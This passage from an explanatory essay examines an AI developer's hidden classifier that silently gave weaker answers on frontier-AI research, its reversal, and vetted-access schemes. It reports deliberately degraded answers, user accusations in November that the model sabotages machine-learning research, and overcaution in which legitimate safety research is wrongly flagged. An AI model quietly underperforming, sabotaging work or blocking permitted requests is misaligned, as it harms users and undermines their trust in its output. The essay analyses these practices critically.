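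When Anthropic apologised, it gave a more practical reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can cover a narrower range of requests, which Anthropic said let it release Fable 5 quickly while catching very few honest users' requests by mistake.

### The case against it

Any remaining mistakes are also harder to correct if users aren't told they are getting a weaker model, just as they are when a company secretly alters answers for suspected distillers. Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests, and users' complaints have helped the company improve the classifiers. Without notices, the company could have widened the restriction later, and users would have seen at most that the model seemed a little worse.

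Safety researchers were among the users most likely to trigger the safeguards, because studying how to make pretraining safer, or how a model works internally, involves much of the same code as building a model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author spoke to in the first day could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguards, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 as a result. The policy could therefore slow down safety research even when no classifier flags it.

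The same doubt applies to every poor answer, since models also make many mistakes on their own. Suppose 3 per cent of Fable 5's answers were poor for ordinary reasons, and every silently weakened answer was poor too. Across all traffic, deliberately weakening 0.03 per cent of answers would explain only about one poor answer in 100. But for a team that builds training systems and has 30 per cent of its requests flagged, weakening would explain more than nine in ten. A researcher near the boundary couldn't tell which situation they were in.

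Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by a researcher who builds open models, accepts Anthropic's right to use visible filters but calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". It also describes the policy as a way to entrench the company's lead. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues its own aims against its user's wishes. Here the aims would be the company's, but subtly worse code would harm the user just as much.

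If models like Fable 5 speed up AI research, a company that keeps the full version for itself and its chosen partners can pull further ahead of academics and smaller developers, whether or not it tells them about the restriction. The visible policy addresses the complaint about deception but not the worry about power. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

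Anthropic had disclosed that the policy existed, but only in a long technical document, while its launch post told users that they would hear about every fallback. This was better than complete secrecy, but an honest user who knows that some answers are deliberately weak, and doesn't know which, has reason to be suspicious and no way to resolve the suspicion. The reversal was therefore right, even though it had a drawback.

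### More false positives, but visible ones

The drawback was that more people lost access to the full model. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* linked to Anthropic's announcement and described the trade-off as a much higher rate of false positives. The commenter had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while asking the model to check and repair the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, a task very different from designing a chip. The answer was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been notified.

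One user's experience can't establish how often the classifier flags harmless requests, and Anthropic hasn't published a rate. But the experience fits the company's explanation, and Anthropic acknowledges in the revised system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. When the restriction was silent, Anthropic could keep it narrow because attackers couldn't easily find its edges. Once they could see each flag, Anthropic needed a wider margin, so the classifier flagged more harmless requests.

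Errors are easier for users to deal with when they are visible. The user in this case knew which model had answered, could rephrase the question or take it to another company, and could report the mistake. Anthropic's help page now describes the restricted area as a "narrow set" of tasks, including distributed training systems, chip design, and kernels (small programs that each carry out one of a model's basic calculations) for certain non-standard chips. The classifier may have become more precise since June, but the help page's description doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

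### The accusations of November 2026

Some users remained suspicious after the policy ended. In late November, Pietro Schirano, a developer whose LinkedIn profile mentions past contract work for Anthropic, posted that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool that sends such work to other companies' models. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that other users made similar complaints, some about different kinds of task.

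Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is running for a customer. He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as kernel work, during training. The company attributed the complaints to Claude being too cautious.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Schirano said Claude admitted to mistakes when he confronted it, but a model will often apologise for an error whatever caused it. A better test would compare the quality of the model's code over many attempts at the same programming task, described as AI research in half of them and as something else in the rest, but Pearl reports no such comparison.

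The denial is also narrower than it may sound. A skill that Anthropic limited in training is missing or weak for everyone who uses those weights, and users get no notice when this affects their work. Unlike the June policy, this approach uses no classifier to pick out particular requests, so there are no false positives in the usual sense. But a researcher who needs a fast kernel still gets a worse one than Anthropic could have provided, and may not know why. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing a list of the skills they have limited in training.

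### Vetted access

Making a classifier more precise may never be enough to help a biologist whose ordinary work keeps triggering it, because attackers can ask the same questions. With vetted access, the developer instead checks the applicant once and then turns off the relevant classifier for that account. This also removes the classifier's false positives for that account, though impostors and shared logins remain a risk.

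In June, Anthropic announced plans for such a programme in biology. Members would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. The biosecurity laboratory could therefore use the full model for virology but would still get the weaker model for hacking questions. The programme was to start within weeks with a small number of researchers from various life-science organisations, working on basic research and new treatments.

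Five months later, it was still unclear to outsiders how to get access. According to the help page, Anthropic plans to consider ways of opening up access for biology and defensive security research, and promises details of eligibility and how to apply. Some researchers may have joined by invitation in the meantime, but a laboratory without an invitation could only sign up for news.

Security workers have more options, but the models they can use differ in capability. Glasswing partners get Mythos 5. Others with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which eases restrictions on Opus models but not on Fable. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.8 per cent for an Opus model. A small company that maintains widely used software could therefore pass Anthropic's verification and still have a far weaker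 tool than a large partner defending similar code.

OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies on verifying users' identities. This can open access to far more people, including independent researchers, than a list of chosen partners can. But verifying someone's identity reveals little about what they intend to do, so the company still has to monitor how they use the model.

All of these schemes favour people who can document what they do. An established laboratory has an institutional address, a publication record and staff to handle applications. A student, a self-taught security researcher or a scientist at a little-known institute may have an equally good reason for asking but much less evidence to support it. Confidentiality rules can exclude others. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it detect attacks, so neither model suits an organisation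 that can't let a supplier store its data.

The programmes that Anthropic has described cover biology and cybersecurity, and none exempts AI researchers from the classifier for frontier model development. If the classifier keeps sending a safety researcher's work to the weaker model by mistake, the researcher can report each error but cannot apply for an exemption. An exemption would be awkward to design, since the best-qualified applicants would often work for Anthropic's competitors.

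The company said it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, which also restricted both models. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the government lifted those restrictions after a several-week dispute.
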